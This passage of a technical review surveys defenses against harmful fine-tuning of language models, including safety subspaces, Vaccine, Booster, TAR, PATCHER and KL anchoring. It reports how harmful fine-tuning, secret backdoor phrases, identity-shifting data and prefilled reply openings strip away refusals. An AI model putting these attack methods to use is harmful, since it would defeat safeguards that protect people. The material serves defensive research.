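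| Top half of the difference | 25% | 3.51 | 26% | 2.61 |
| Random half of the difference | 23% | 3.37 | 25% | 2.09 |
| Half from a random matrix | 22% | 3.34 | 25% | 2.15 |
| All | 36% | 4.07 | 30% | 3.41 |

The top directions strengthened the effects of both kinds of training. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these are simply directions in which any update has a large effect. That fits the results for Llama-3.2 1B well, but in Llama-2 7B the top directions' advantage over random ones was larger for harm than for accuracy. The top half transmitted 52% of the increase in harm, compared with 21% to 25% for the random halves, and 60% of the gain in accuracy, compared with 50% for the random halves. This is a problem for a defense that lets updates move freely along the weight difference. It also leaves open whether removing those directions could reduce harm more than accuracy.

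In the second test, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on a mixture of mathematics and 20% harmful examples, which raised its harm grade from 1.74 to 3.08 and its accuracy from 20% to 30%. They then removed the part of the update inside the subspace. As they removed more directions, harm and accuracy fell together. Removing the top directions reduced accuracy more than removing random ones did, while harm fell at about the same rate either way. If harm had its own subspace, harm should have fallen much faster than accuracy.

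The detailed scores published for this second test are hard to use because their captions describe the opposite projection. The scores also rise with the number of directions, as they would if the projection had kept those directions. The evidence for which way the result goes therefore comes from the paper's text and graphs.

Several checks support the general conclusion. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, projecting one layer at a time didn't separate harm from accuracy either. The results also held for a Llama-3.2 1B that the team had safety-trained with direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. On two Qwen models, MMLU scores were stable and the refusal rate on harmless prompts stayed between 3% and 6%, so the changes in harm didn't come from a general loss of ability or from blanket refusal.

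Perhaps some other subspace carries safety. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues measured how far the main directions of different updates overlap. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ span two subspaces with k₁ and k₂ dimensions, then

overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The overlap score is 0 when two subspaces are perpendicular and 1 when one contains the other. Two random 400-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space would score about 0.10. Safety training makes a model safer and harmful fine-tuning makes it less safe, so if both acted on a shared safety subspace, their updates should overlap more than any other pair. They did not in any layer of any model. Harmful and mathematical updates overlapped most with the ordinary starting models, and mathematical and safety updates overlapped most with the purer safety training. Because the score covers hundreds of directions, it could still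 miss one or two that safety training and harmful training share.

The result was similar for activations. The team ran 5,000 mathematics problems and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts through the models and compared the main directions of the activations. The directions for the two harmful sets didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with those for mathematics.

Other researchers have found single activation directions whose removal stops a model from refusing. Ponkshe and colleagues accept those results, but argue that being able to control one fixed model this way does not show that there is a stable, safety-specific subspace that survives fine-tuning. Their study covers only linear subspaces, so safety could still be separable in a nonlinear way.

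### Why a harmless start may not last

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that fine-tuning on an unrelated task soon changes a model along the directions that safety depends on. The earliest updates may miss these directions almost entirely, as would be expected if safety depends on only a few directions among billions.

The first concerns the cost of moving. Let Δθ be the change in the weights since the start. Springer and colleagues measure lost safety as the KL divergence from the starting model to the fine-tuned one, on prompts where safety matters. The divergence is zero at the start and can't be negative, so its slope there is also zero, and the first term that remains is quadratic:

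lost safety = ½ΔθᵀFΔθ + terms of third order

F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the model's outputs respond to small changes in the weights. Its eigenvectors with large eigenvalues are the sensitive directions. Moving the weights a small distance δ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ changes the model's output distribution by a KL divergence of about ½λδ².

The second step concerns how far training moves the weights in those directions. Springer and colleagues treat training as a smooth path along which the weights move with velocity −g, where g is the gradient of the task loss. As the weights move, g changes too. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the task loss, the velocity changes at the rate Hg, and after time t

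Δθ = −tg + ½t²Hg + terms of order t³

If g starts perpendicular to the sensitive directions, the first term adds nothing along them. But Hg may have a component along them, and then the drift grows with t².

The third step squares this drift, because lost safety is quadratic in it. The drift grows as t², so lost safety grows as t⁴, where t is training time. Training for twice as long therefore multiplies lost safety by 16.

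For example, a model might have two weights, a and s, that both start at 0, with task loss −a + 0.2as and lost safety ½s². The gradient starts as (−1, 0), so at first training changes only a. As a grows, the gradient gains a component 0.2a along s, which pushes s down. Between t = 1 and t = 2, s falls from about −0.1 to about −0.4, and lost safety rises 16-fold, from about 0.005 to about 0.08.

The theorem assumes that

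- the starting model is already optimal on the safety prompts (an appendix weakens this);
- a few directions hold nearly all of the curvature in F;
- the task gradient starts nearly perpendicular to those directions;
- Hg has a component of at least some size γ along them, after weighting by F.

If the third assumption fails, safety falls sooner. The drift then grows with the training time t and the loss grows with t², so doubling t multiplies the loss by 4.

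The proof also has a gap. The third-order terms in the first step can be as large as t³, which exceeds t⁴ when t is small, so the bound doesn't guarantee any loss. The gap matters in a modified version of the example, not in the paper, where lost safety is ½(s + 0.1a²)². All four assumptions still hold, with the same F at the start, but the safe region is now the curve s = −0.1a², and training happens to follow it closely. At t = 2, lost safety is about 0.0001 instead of 0.08. Another appendix allows the sensitive directions to rotate during training, but the fourth-power law then holds only if γ is large enough compared with the rotation.

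Springer and colleagues tested parts of the theory but not the exponent, because they didn't measure how harm grows with training time. They estimated F from 100 safe answers and found that a few eigenvalues dominate. Some of this dominance is automatic, since a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues.

They also fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B and Llama-3.2 3B on seven datasets and scored each update by v̂ᵀFv̂, where v̂ is a compressed copy of the update. When they trained all the weights, the score mostly separated harmless data from harmful data and bad advice, but it missed a set of 100 Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had selected because they damage safety. With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harm.

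Training did not damage every model's safety, either. Llama's harm grade was 1.11 before LoRA training on 100 school mathematics problems and 1.10 after, although the same problems raised Qwen's from 1.24 to 3.63. The loss of safety that Springer and colleagues call "inevitable" is inevitable only where their assumptions hold.

### Does the theorem reach methods that project at every step?

Springer and colleagues conclude that null-space projection gives only temporary protection. But their theorem describes training without any projection. Suppose a method removes the part of every step that lies in a fixed subspace with projector P. The velocity is then −(I − P)g, and the part of it inside the subspace is

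−P(I − P)g = −(P − P²)g = 0

because projecting twice is the same as projecting once. The weights never drift into the subspace, however sharply the task loss curves. In the first example, such a method would hold s at 0 and lose no safety.

The defender may still have estimated the subspace inaccurately. If the estimate is off by a small angle φ, in radians, the weights drift by about φt along the true sensitive direction. In the first example, the resulting loss is ½φ²t², so doubling the training time quadruples it.

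The sensitive directions may also change as the weights move. In the second example, holding s at 0 while a grows in proportion to t gives a loss of ½(0.1t²)² = 0.005t⁴. The loss again grows with the fourth power of t, and the projection does more damage than leaving the model undefended. Springer and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that a projection must keep tracking the sensitive directions.

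These errors affect the methods differently. Changes to the weights cause no error in the outputs that GuardSpace's guarantee covers, so its risk lies in later tokens and unfamiliar prompts. SafeGrad recomputes its safety gradient at every step, so it can follow a change of direction, but each step has a finite length and can still raise the safety loss. If that loss is ½(x² + y²), a step of length η at right angles to the gradient raises it by ½η². Ten steps of 0.1 add 0.05, while a hundred steps of 0.01 cover the same distance and add 0.005. A lower learning rate reduces this error, but it doesn't help with safety prompts that SafeGrad's sample fails to represent.

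### Damage without conflicting data

SafeGrad and SPF are based on the assumption that a model becomes less safe when task gradients conflict with safety. In September 2026, Guo and colleagues tested whether training on low-conflict data preserves safety. They used two published selection methods to rank harmless Alpaca examples by how much their gradients conflict with safety, then trained three versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 100 low-conflict or 100 random examples. Before this training, the attack success rates were between 0 and 6.2%.

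Random examples raised it to between 63% and 83%. Low-conflict examples raised it to between 53% and 55% with one selection method and between 62% and 71% with the other. Guo and colleagues call the damage from random, high-conflict and low-conflict examples comparable, but they give no figures for the high-conflict sets. Low-conflict data did less damage than random data in five of the six comparisons. Conflict seems to worsen the damage but not to be necessary for it. This is weaker evidence against removing conflicts at every step, because examples that don't conflict with safety at the start may do so later.

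The largest safety-specific change was in the last layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the largest Fisher eigenvalue in the last layer's output matrix grew 11.2-fold on safety data, but only 1.2-fold on science questions in a parallel experiment. The middle layers became less sensitive.

Guo and colleagues converted the activations after each layer directly into scores for refusal and compliance words. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal score still rose from layer to layer, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher. This resembles the case where the refusal weight stays at 3 while the compliance weight grows to 4. On their account, the model still detects harmful requests, but its last layers no longer turn this into a refusal.

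They also copied the starting model's activation after the final layer into the fine-tuned model, which restored 96.9% of refusal's lead over compliance. That figure proves little, because only a normalization and the conversion into word scores follow the final layer, so the swap would undo nearly any change in behaviour. The results at earlier layers, where the same swap restored less, are more informative.

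Their recovery experiments are better evidence that the knowledge survives. For the version with the most safety training, making each reply start with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut attack success from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing any weights. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring attack success to 0%. Protecting the model's ability to recognise harm would therefore not be enough, because fine-tuning can stop the refusals without damaging that ability.

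### The case for partial separation

Kim and colleagues reply that safety and task learning are less mixed in WSR-Tune's coordinates than in a model's ordinary weights. On the safety-tuned Llama-2-7B, freezing 10% of the weights in WSR-Tune's coordinates gave an average attack success of 14.7%, lower than the 18.4% from freezing 50% of the original weights.

They also measured how selective the frozen part is, using safety and mathematics examples that were not used to choose it. In the original coordinates, it covered 32.1% of the squared size of the safety activations and 28.7% of the mathematics activations, a ratio of 1.12, where 1 would mean no selectivity. In the new coordinates, it covered 53.0% and 35.9%, a ratio of 1.48. The new coordinates separate safety from mathematics better, but the frozen part still restricts over a third of what the mathematics examples use.

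A defense may work in practice without directions that serve safety alone, provided the task can be learned with the remaining directions. GuardSpace's random projector failed, which suggests that the choice of subspace matters.

Ponkshe and colleagues' removal test used output directions taken from weight differences, whereas GuardSpace and WSR-Tune protect a layer's response to particular inputs. The test therefore doesn't settle whether these two methods protect a separate safety subspace. Repeating it with input directions, and with an equal number of random directions as a control, would show how much of their protection is specific to safety.

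## Can a model be trained in advance to withstand later weight changes?

The methods in the last two sections protect a model only if whoever fine-tunes it applies them. A developer can avoid this dependence by using safety training to build the protection into the starting model's weights. But the developer has to guess what the later changes will look like, and training against one kind of disturbance protects much less against longer or different ones.

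Vaccine, T-Vaccine, Booster and TAR, the best-known methods of this kind, all date from 2024. Newer methods have outperformed them in some tests but still build on them.

### The worst disturbance within a bound

Ordinary safety training looks for weights w with a low safety loss L(w), which is typically the loss on safe answers to harmful prompts. Perturbation-robust training looks for weights where the loss stays low even after the worst disturbance ε of length ρ or less:

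min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) ]

The inner maximization finds the disturbance that raises the safety loss most, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to keep the loss low despite it.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight w and its safety loss has two minima. Near w = 0 the loss is 8w², and near w = 3 it is 0.1 + 0.5(w − 3)². Ordinary training favours w = 0, where the loss is 0 instead of 0.1. That minimum is sharp, so a shift of 0.5 raises the loss to 2. The minimum at w = 3 is flat, and the same shift raises its loss only to 0.225. With ρ = 0.5, the solution to the min-max problem is therefore w = 3. Flatness protects only against limited shifts, since a shift of 2 from w = 3 raises the loss to 2.1.

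### Disturbing the activations

Vaccine (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) disturbs a model's hidden embeddings, the activations that leave each attention module, instead of its weights. Huang, Hu and Liu chose this target because of an effect they call harmful embedding drift. They fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on film reviews mixed with harmful examples, then measured how far its embeddings had moved on the prompts from its safety training. Both the drift and the harmful score rose with the proportion of harmful examples. They conjectured that drift causes the loss of safety, because a displaced embedding may no longer carry the right information about the prompt. This evidence is only a correlation, and later experiments suggest that drift and harm do not always rise together.

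Disturbing the embeddings can simulate an unknown weight update. If fine-tuning adds ΔW to a layer's weights, the layer's output changes from Wx to Wx + ΔWx, so the next layer receives the old embedding plus a disturbance. Vaccine trains the model to withstand such disturbances, using two passes at every step of safety training.

In the first pass, it computes the gradient g_l of the safety loss with respect to the embedding at each layer l. For small disturbances, the loss rises by about the sum of the products ε_l · g_l. Under a bound ρ on the combined length of all the disturbances, the largest rise comes from

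ε_l = ρ g_l / ‖(g_1, …, g_L)‖

In the second pass, the method adds these disturbances to the embeddings and computes the weight gradient that the optimizer uses for its step. For example, if two layers have gradients of 3 and 4, the combined length is 5. With ρ = 2, the disturbances are 1.2 and 1.6, and they raise the loss by about 3 × 1.2 + 4 × 1.6 = 10. The extra pass roughly doubles the time per step, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds in the paper's tests, but uses almost no extra memory.

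In the main experiment on Vaccine, Llama-2-7B received either that method or ordinary safety training before being fine-tuned on 1,000 film-review examples. When 5% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, Vaccine lowered the harmful score from 52.6% to 42.8%, but at 20% it lowered the score only from 60.0% to 56.6%. Average task accuracy was 93.4% with Vaccine, compared with 94.4% with ordinary safety training.

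Much of that advantage was present without any harmful data, when the harmful score was 48.6% with ordinary training and 42.4% with Vaccine. As contamination increased from zero to 20%, the score rose by 11.4 points with ordinary training and by 14.2 with Vaccine. Vaccine thus produced a safer model and protected it well against light contamination, but it did not slow the damage from heavy contamination.

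The direction of the disturbance matters as well as its size. With ρ = 2, Vaccine had a harmful score of 49.0% and an accuracy of 93.6%. Random noise strong enough to lower the harmful score to 53.6% reduced accuracy to 69.6%. Raising ρ to 10 lowered Vaccine's harmful score to 44.2% and its accuracy to 89.0%.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Vaccine*, found that disturbing every layer is counterproductive. When they disturbed about the first 20 of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers, the harmful score after fine-tuning was 14.6%, compared with 23.8% when they disturbed all 32. The last ten layers also had small gradients on harmful answers, which suggested that layers could be chosen by gradient size without trying every combination.

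Their method, T-Vaccine, measures the length s_l of each layer's embedding gradient on harmful data and selects layer l with probability

p_l = s_l / (s_1 + … + s_L)

If three layers have gradients of length 3, 2 and 1, their probabilities of being drawn are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. At each step, T-Vaccine draws eight layers, disturbs and trains them, and freezes the others. It updates the probabilities at regular intervals. At 10% contamination, the harmful score was 30.9% with ordinary safety training, 23.8% with Vaccine and 15.0% with T-Vaccine. At 40%, the scores were 79.2%, 59.9% and 48.3%. Memory use fell from 34.3 to 23.5 gigabytes, so the method fits on a high-end consumer graphics card.

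Guo and colleagues' finding that harmless fine-tuning raised safety-specific sensitivity most in the last layers is in some tension with this result. Both can be true, because this result concerns where to add disturbances during safety training, while theirs concerns where later fine-tuning does its damage. But a defense that seldom trains the last layers could leave them exposed.

### Slowing the fall of harmful loss

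Vaccine trains only on safe answers. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), from the same group, also used harmful ones in *Booster*. They observed that fine-tuning on harmful data quickly lowers the model's loss on harmful answers, including ones it has never seen, while fine-tuning on film reviews raises that loss slightly. Booster is designed to slow the drop caused by harmful data.

Let f(w) be the loss on safe answers and h(w) the loss on harmful answers. Booster simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning, of fixed length α:

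w′ = w − α∇h(w) / ‖∇h(w)‖

It then minimizes

f(w) + λ[h(w) − h(w′)]

The bracket is the amount by which the simulated step lowers the harmful loss. An exact gradient of this expression would need second derivatives, which are expensive for a large model. Booster therefore treats the step from w to w′ as a constant shift, which gives the training gradient

∇f(w) + λ[∇h(w) − ∇h(w′)]

Each of the three gradients needs its own pass through the model. Safety training took 1.86 hours, compared with 0.54 for ordinary training and 1.06 for Vaccine.

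For small α, the bracketed term is about α‖∇h(w)‖, so Booster penalizes a steep harmful loss. Suppose two versions of a model have the same harmful loss, but with a slope of 4 in the first and 0.5 in the second. A step of α = 0.1 lowers the loss by about 0.4 in the first and 0.05 in the second. With λ = 5, the penalties are about 2 and 0.25, so training with Booster favors the second version.

A loss can have a gentle slope because it is stuck at a high value or because it is already near a minimum. Huang and colleagues' measurements fit the second explanation better. The model's loss on harmful examples was lower after Booster's safety training than after ordinary safety training, and it then fell slowly during fine-tuning. The model still refused, but it had not become less able to produce harmful text.

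The table shows their results for Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning on 1,000 film-review examples.

| Harmful score (%) | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contamination | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 5% | 21.9 | 12.1 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 33.7 | 28.3 | 8.3 |
| 15% | 49.3 | 44.1 | 14.2 |
| 20% | 61.7 | 55.2 | 25.5 |
| Average task accuracy | 90.4 | 92.9 | 93.0 |

Booster did much better than Vaccine here, but its protection weakened as the number of fine-tuning examples grew. At 10% contamination, its harmful score rose from 3.8% with 500 examples to 50.9% with 2,500. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, it lowered the harmful score only from 40.7% to 36.7%.

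Booster's simulated step has to be the right size. The harmful score was 31.8% without a simulated step, 4.7% with a step size α of 0.01, 8.3% with 0.1, and 72.4% with 0.5. Huang and colleagues suggest that too large a step no longer resembles real fine-tuning and makes training unstable. Li and colleagues note in their survey that Vaccine's ρ must also be tuned carefully. Booster needs few harmful examples, but 20 were too few. The harmful score was 5.1% with 50 examples and 54.0% with 20.

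Booster is applied before fine-tuning, so a provider can add another defense during fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues combined it with Lisa, which alternates between training on safety data and on the customer's data. On school mathematics problems, the average harmful score fell from 11.5% with Booster alone to 1.9% with both, but task accuracy fell from 18.1% to 13.8%.

### Safer answers or more refusals?

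Vaccine disturbs embeddings and Booster disturbs weights, so a developer can use both in the same training step. Huang and colleagues tried this in 2024 with a safety dataset of 500 examples. The average harmful score was 62.1% for Vaccine, 45.1% for Booster and 41.2% for the combination. The combination's task accuracy was 0.7 points below Booster's.

In September 2026, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, tested essentially the same combination under the name VaccineBooster. Each step computes Booster's two harmful gradients, restores the original weights, and then runs Vaccine's two passes on safe answers. If g_safe is the gradient from Vaccine's second pass, the optimizer uses

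g_safe + λ[∇h(w) − ∇h(w′)]

This takes about four passes per step, compared with one for ordinary training.

The new part is the evaluation, which measures refusals and the harmfulness of answers separately. Akram and colleagues fine-tuned each safety-trained Llama-2-7B on 500 harmful examples and no task data. They then gave each model ten harmful requests, counted the replies containing a refusal phrase, and scored every reply with OpenAI's moderation tool on a scale from 0 (safest) to 1 (most harmful).

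| After harmful fine-tuning | Refusals | Moderation score |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine only | 30% | 0.411 |
| Booster only | 50% | 0.401 |
| VaccineBooster | 20% | 0.315 |
| VaccineBooster, second run | 40% | 0.329 |

Before the attack, the models trained with each of the three methods refused every request. Afterwards, the combination had the lowest moderation score but refused less often than Booster alone, so its lower score seems to reflect safer content rather than more refusals. Increasing Vaccine's disturbance from ρ = 2 to ρ = 4 lowered the moderation score further, from 0.329 to 0.221, but left the refusal rate at 40%.

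The evidence is very weak. With ten requests, refusal rates of 50% and 20% mean five refusals and two, a difference that Akram and colleagues report as statistically insignificant (p = 0.35). The two runs of the same combination differed by 20 percentage points. The experiment also didn't include a model with ordinary safety training, so it doesn't show that any of the three methods helped.

Akram and colleagues also used a much smaller λ by default (0.001) than Huang and colleagues (5). In the original Booster experiments, even λ = 0.1 left the harmful score at 25.6%, compared with 8.3% at λ = 5. The two studies' training setups differ, but the model labelled "Booster only" may have been close to one with ordinary safety training.

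### Simulating whole attacks

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) simulates many steps of fine-tuning, whereas Booster simulates one. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues designed TAR for models whose weights anyone can download (*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, 2024). They mainly wanted to stop attackers from recovering hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, but they also tested TAR on refusals.

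They first install an ordinary safeguard, which scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text. Each step of TAR training then works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At several points along the way, measure on separate hazardous text how well the model has resisted.
3. Update the original weights θ so that the next attack makes less progress.

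The training loss is

λ × average of L_resist(attack(θ)) + L_retain(θ)

L_resist is low when the attack has failed. L_retain preserves the model's other abilities. It combines the ordinary language loss on harmless text with an activation anchor, which is the squared distance between the current activations and those the model had before TAR training. Like Booster, TAR treats the simulated attack as a constant shift of the weights, which avoids differentiating through 64 optimizer steps.

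The choice of L_resist was crucial. TAR maximizes entropy, which is highest when the model gives every possible next token the same probability. This kept the attacker's loss high throughout the simulated attack. When Tamirisa and colleagues instead tried maximizing the attacker's own loss, it rose sharply for the first few attack steps and then quickly fell. Huang and colleagues had a similar problem with a one-step version, in which the model collapsed into repeating a single word.

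Tamirisa and colleagues tested the result on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with multiple-choice questions related to hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25%. They ran 26 attacks of 500 steps each, varying the data, optimizer, learning rate, batch size and whether the attacker used LoRA. The undefended model scored 70.5%. With TAR, the model scored 28.1% before any attack and an average of 35.2% after the attacks. With the best earlier method, it scored 29.9% before the attacks and 61.3% after.

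This protection lowered accuracy on general knowledge questions outside the restricted subject from 67.3% to 54.7%. Harmless fine-tuning still worked. Training on economics text raised economics scores from 59.7% to 64.7%, while the score on hazardous questions rose only to 30.1%. But after attacks that TAR resisted, the model's general abilities were poor too, so an honest user whose data accidentally includes restricted material could end up with a damaged model.

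TAR was also less effective at preserving refusals. After harmful fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Before fine-tuning, TAR had raised the jailbreak success rate from 14.7% to 31.4%.

TAR's resistance depended on which attacks were simulated during training. All six simulated biology attacks updated every weight, at one of two learning rates. TAR was less reliable against LoRA attacks and against some learning rates outside that set. An earlier version had also failed against attacks that combine a period of training on harmless text with a period on biology, which brought the hazardous score to 58.7%. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step version of these attacks to the simulated set, the score fell to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. Developers can therefore patch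 a weakness this way, but only after they have found it.

Outside researchers found that TAR's resistance at 1,000 fine-tuning steps varied with the order of the attacker's data. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed this and traced their earlier, more favourable result to a software bug that had reused shuffling orders from training. At 500 steps, resistance was consistent across orders.

### Longer attacks and different data

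Some newer methods avoid simulation. According to *SLDR* (2026), LoX takes the main low-rank directions of the weight change that safety training produced and moves the weights further along them, with no extra training. LoX relies on the same kind of weight difference as Safe LoRA and AsFT, so Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that such directions also amplify ordinary learning is relevant to it too.

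PATCHER makes the simulated attack longer. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents it as a defense for the case where the attacker updates every weight, which Vaccine and Booster did not test. PATCHER first runs 300 steps of harmful fine-tuning and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then trains the model for 1,000 steps on

½L(θ + δ) + ½L(θ)

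where L is the loss on safe answers. The model thus learns to give safe answers both with and without the attack's weight change. PATCHER repeats the cycle 15 times. Reusing δ saves it from simulating a new attack at every step, so training takes 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training.

The case for longer simulations comes partly from a bound on the error in the training gradient. If the later attack takes T_later steps and the simulated one takes T_sim steps, up to T_later, the relative error is at most about

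η[M₋T_later + M₊G(T_later − T_sim)]

Here η is the learning rate, M₋ and M₊ limit how quickly the gradients of the harmful and safe losses change, and G limits the size of the harmful gradient relative to the safe one. A longer simulation shrinks the second term, but the first remains even when the simulation is as long as the real attack. The bound assumes that the simulated attack uses the same data and learning rate as the real one.

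In the main test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters was fine-tuned for 2,000 steps on 800 mathematics problems and 200 harmful examples. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the attack success rate was 18.2% with PATCHER and 56.0% with ordinary safety training. The rate was 57.4% with Booster, 72.6% with Vaccine and 91.2% with TAR, so none of these 2024 methods improved on ordinary training under this attack. PATCHER gave little protection when its simulated attacks lasted only 50 steps. Protection improved quickly up to 300 steps and then levelled off, so the simulated attacks didn't have to be as long as the real one.

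The data mattered at least as much as the length. PATCHER's simulated attacks used harmful answers from BeaverTails, and the 18.2% was for attacks that drew on the same dataset. With harmful data from PKU-SafeRLHF, attack success was 37.1%, compared with 70.4% for ordinary training. With Toxic-DPO, it was 71.4%, compared with 76.1%, so most of the benefit was gone. An attacker who holds the weights can choose such data. A later section covers tests under those conditions, including the benchmark TamperBench.

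## What does it achieve to keep outputs close to those of the starting model?

Anchoring weights requires a theory of where safety sits in the network. Anchoring outputs doesn't, because it compares the probabilities that the old and new models give to each possible next token. The simplest version adds a KL penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

loss = average of [−log p(y | x)] + β × average of KL(p ‖ p_start)

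Here p is the model in training, p_start is a frozen copy of the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty, as λ did earlier. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, compute both averages on the task data, as Kaczér and colleagues do, so the penalty doesn't directly measure change on other prompts.

Suppose a model receives film reviews and dangerous requests. It starts with a probability of 0.1 of giving the correct one-word label for a review, and 0.1 of answering a dangerous request with "Sure". Training can adjust two weights. The weight u raises only the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), of the label, while w raises the log-odds of the label and of "Sure" by the same amount. To raise the label's probability to 0.5, the two weights together must add ln 9, or about 2.2, to its log-odds.

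| What raises the label to 0.5 | Penalty on reviews | Probability of "Sure" |
|---|---|---|
| u alone | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| u and w equally | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| w alone | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The penalty is the same in all three cases. It can still help, because gradient descent would move both weights equally here. A penalty strong enough to stop the label at 0.25 would also stop "Sure" at 0.16, but it would halve the task learning. If the defender computed the penalty on dangerous requests instead, it would limit changes to w but not to u.

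### How far a penalty on task data reaches

A model uses mostly the same weights for different real prompts, so change in its outputs on the fine-tuning task is some evidence of change elsewhere. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use under dozens of settings. A quadratic function of the KL divergence on the new task explained 71% of the variation in how much the model's performance fell on unrelated tests. Those tests covered general abilities, such as knowledge and coding, and none measured refusals. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52, and cases where a larger divergence came with less forgetting.

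Elcock and colleagues fine-tuned two models with 3 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, then compared 112 results on refusals, truthfulness, sycophancy, power-seeking and other dispositions with those of the starting models. Without a penalty, the results changed by 4.68 percentage points on average. With β at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, they changed by 4.26, 3.80 and 2.29 points. A penalty applied on mathematics and code therefore also reduced changes in other behaviour, though the strongest penalty removed only about half of the change, and each figure rests on single training runs.

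Less drift doesn't always make a model safer, either. Across the four models that Elcock and colleagues fine-tuned without a penalty, about as many traits improved as got worse, and the penalty reduces both kinds of change. A later section covers the penalty's effects on emergent misalignment and task learning.

SafeGrad, the gradient-editing method described earlier, computes its KL term on harmful prompts. Yi and colleagues compared this term with ordinary training on written refusals, using gradient editing in both cases. With ten harmful prompts, the harmful score was 4.6% with the KL term and 31.5% with written refusals, which needed at least 100 prompts to reach comparable safety. They attribute the difference to the starting model supplying a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position, while a written refusal supplies only one correct token. But the test prompts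 came from the same collection as the safety prompts, so the result may overstate how well very small samples work.

### Why the first few tokens matter most

A defender can also constrain some parts of the output more tightly than others. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) make the case for this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They gave 330 harmful requests to the pretrained Llama-2-7B, and GPT-4 judged 68.6% of its replies harmful. When they forced every reply to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. For Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A pretrained model already tends to complete a refusal that has begun, so safety training can succeed by teaching the model little more than how to begin one.

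Current safety training seems to change mainly the first few tokens of a model's reply. Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the safety-trained and pretrained models at each position of a harmful answer, and found it far higher over the first few tokens than later. They call this shallow safety alignment. Anyone who can write the start of the model's reply can therefore get around it. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given the first 40.

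*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) explains this with a proof that, under its assumptions, training on refusals and training on preference pairs both send very little gradient to late positions, so the model's behaviour there stays close to that of the pretrained model. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still treats shallowness as a known property of current models, but it also describes a way to train a model without it. That model writes an assessment of the request before deciding how to respond, and the effect of safety training peaks around the decision. A defense that constrained only the first five tokens would presumably miss much of what matters in such a model.

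Fine-tuning also does its damage at the first tokens of a response. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the output probabilities changed most at those tokens, and attack success rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two optimizer steps and to 87.9% after six. They suggest a similar cause for the damage from harmless data. The chat model tends to open with a phrase like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while task examples usually start with the answer. This mismatch produces large gradients on the opening tokens, which may also disrupt refusals. When the model was trained on dialogue summaries, attack success was already 22.1% after ten steps and only 25.5% after more than 600.

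### Constraining the opening

Qi and colleagues therefore designed a loss that restrains each position separately. Let r_t be the probability that the model in training gives to the t-th token of a training reply, divided by the probability that the starting model gives it. The loss for the reply is

−Σ_t (2/β_t) log σ(β_t log r_t), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Its gradient is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient for each token, multiplied by a weight:

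weight = 2 / (1 + r_t^β_t)

At the start of training r_t is 1, so the weight is 1 and learning proceeds as usual. If a harmful example then raises the probability of "Sure" from 0.1 to 0.5, r_t becomes 5, and the weight falls to 0.92 if β_t is 0.1 or to 0.08 if β_t is 2. Qi and colleagues set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for all later ones. The method needs only the customer's data, with no harmful prompts. Because the weight is never negative, the loss can slow the rise in a token's probability but, unlike a KL penalty, can't reverse it.

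The tests covered Llama-2-7B-Chat on three attacks and several harmless tasks. In the identity-shifting attack, the examples teach the model that it is an absolutely obedient agent. In the backdoor attack, the model learns to comply only when a secret phrase appears.

| Result (%) | Ordinary loss | β = 0.1 everywhere | β = 2 everywhere | Strong on the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, harmful examples | 88.9 | 86.2 | 0.5 | 4.6 |
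| Attack success, identity shifting | 79.5 | 41.6 | 3.4 | 8.1 |
| Attack success, backdoor phrase present | 90.9 | 74.4 | 1.4 | 10.9 |
| Word overlap with reference summaries | 51.7 | 51.7 | 42.5 | 50.1 |
| School mathematics accuracy (GSM8K) | 41.7 | 39.4 | 2.1 | 37.4 |

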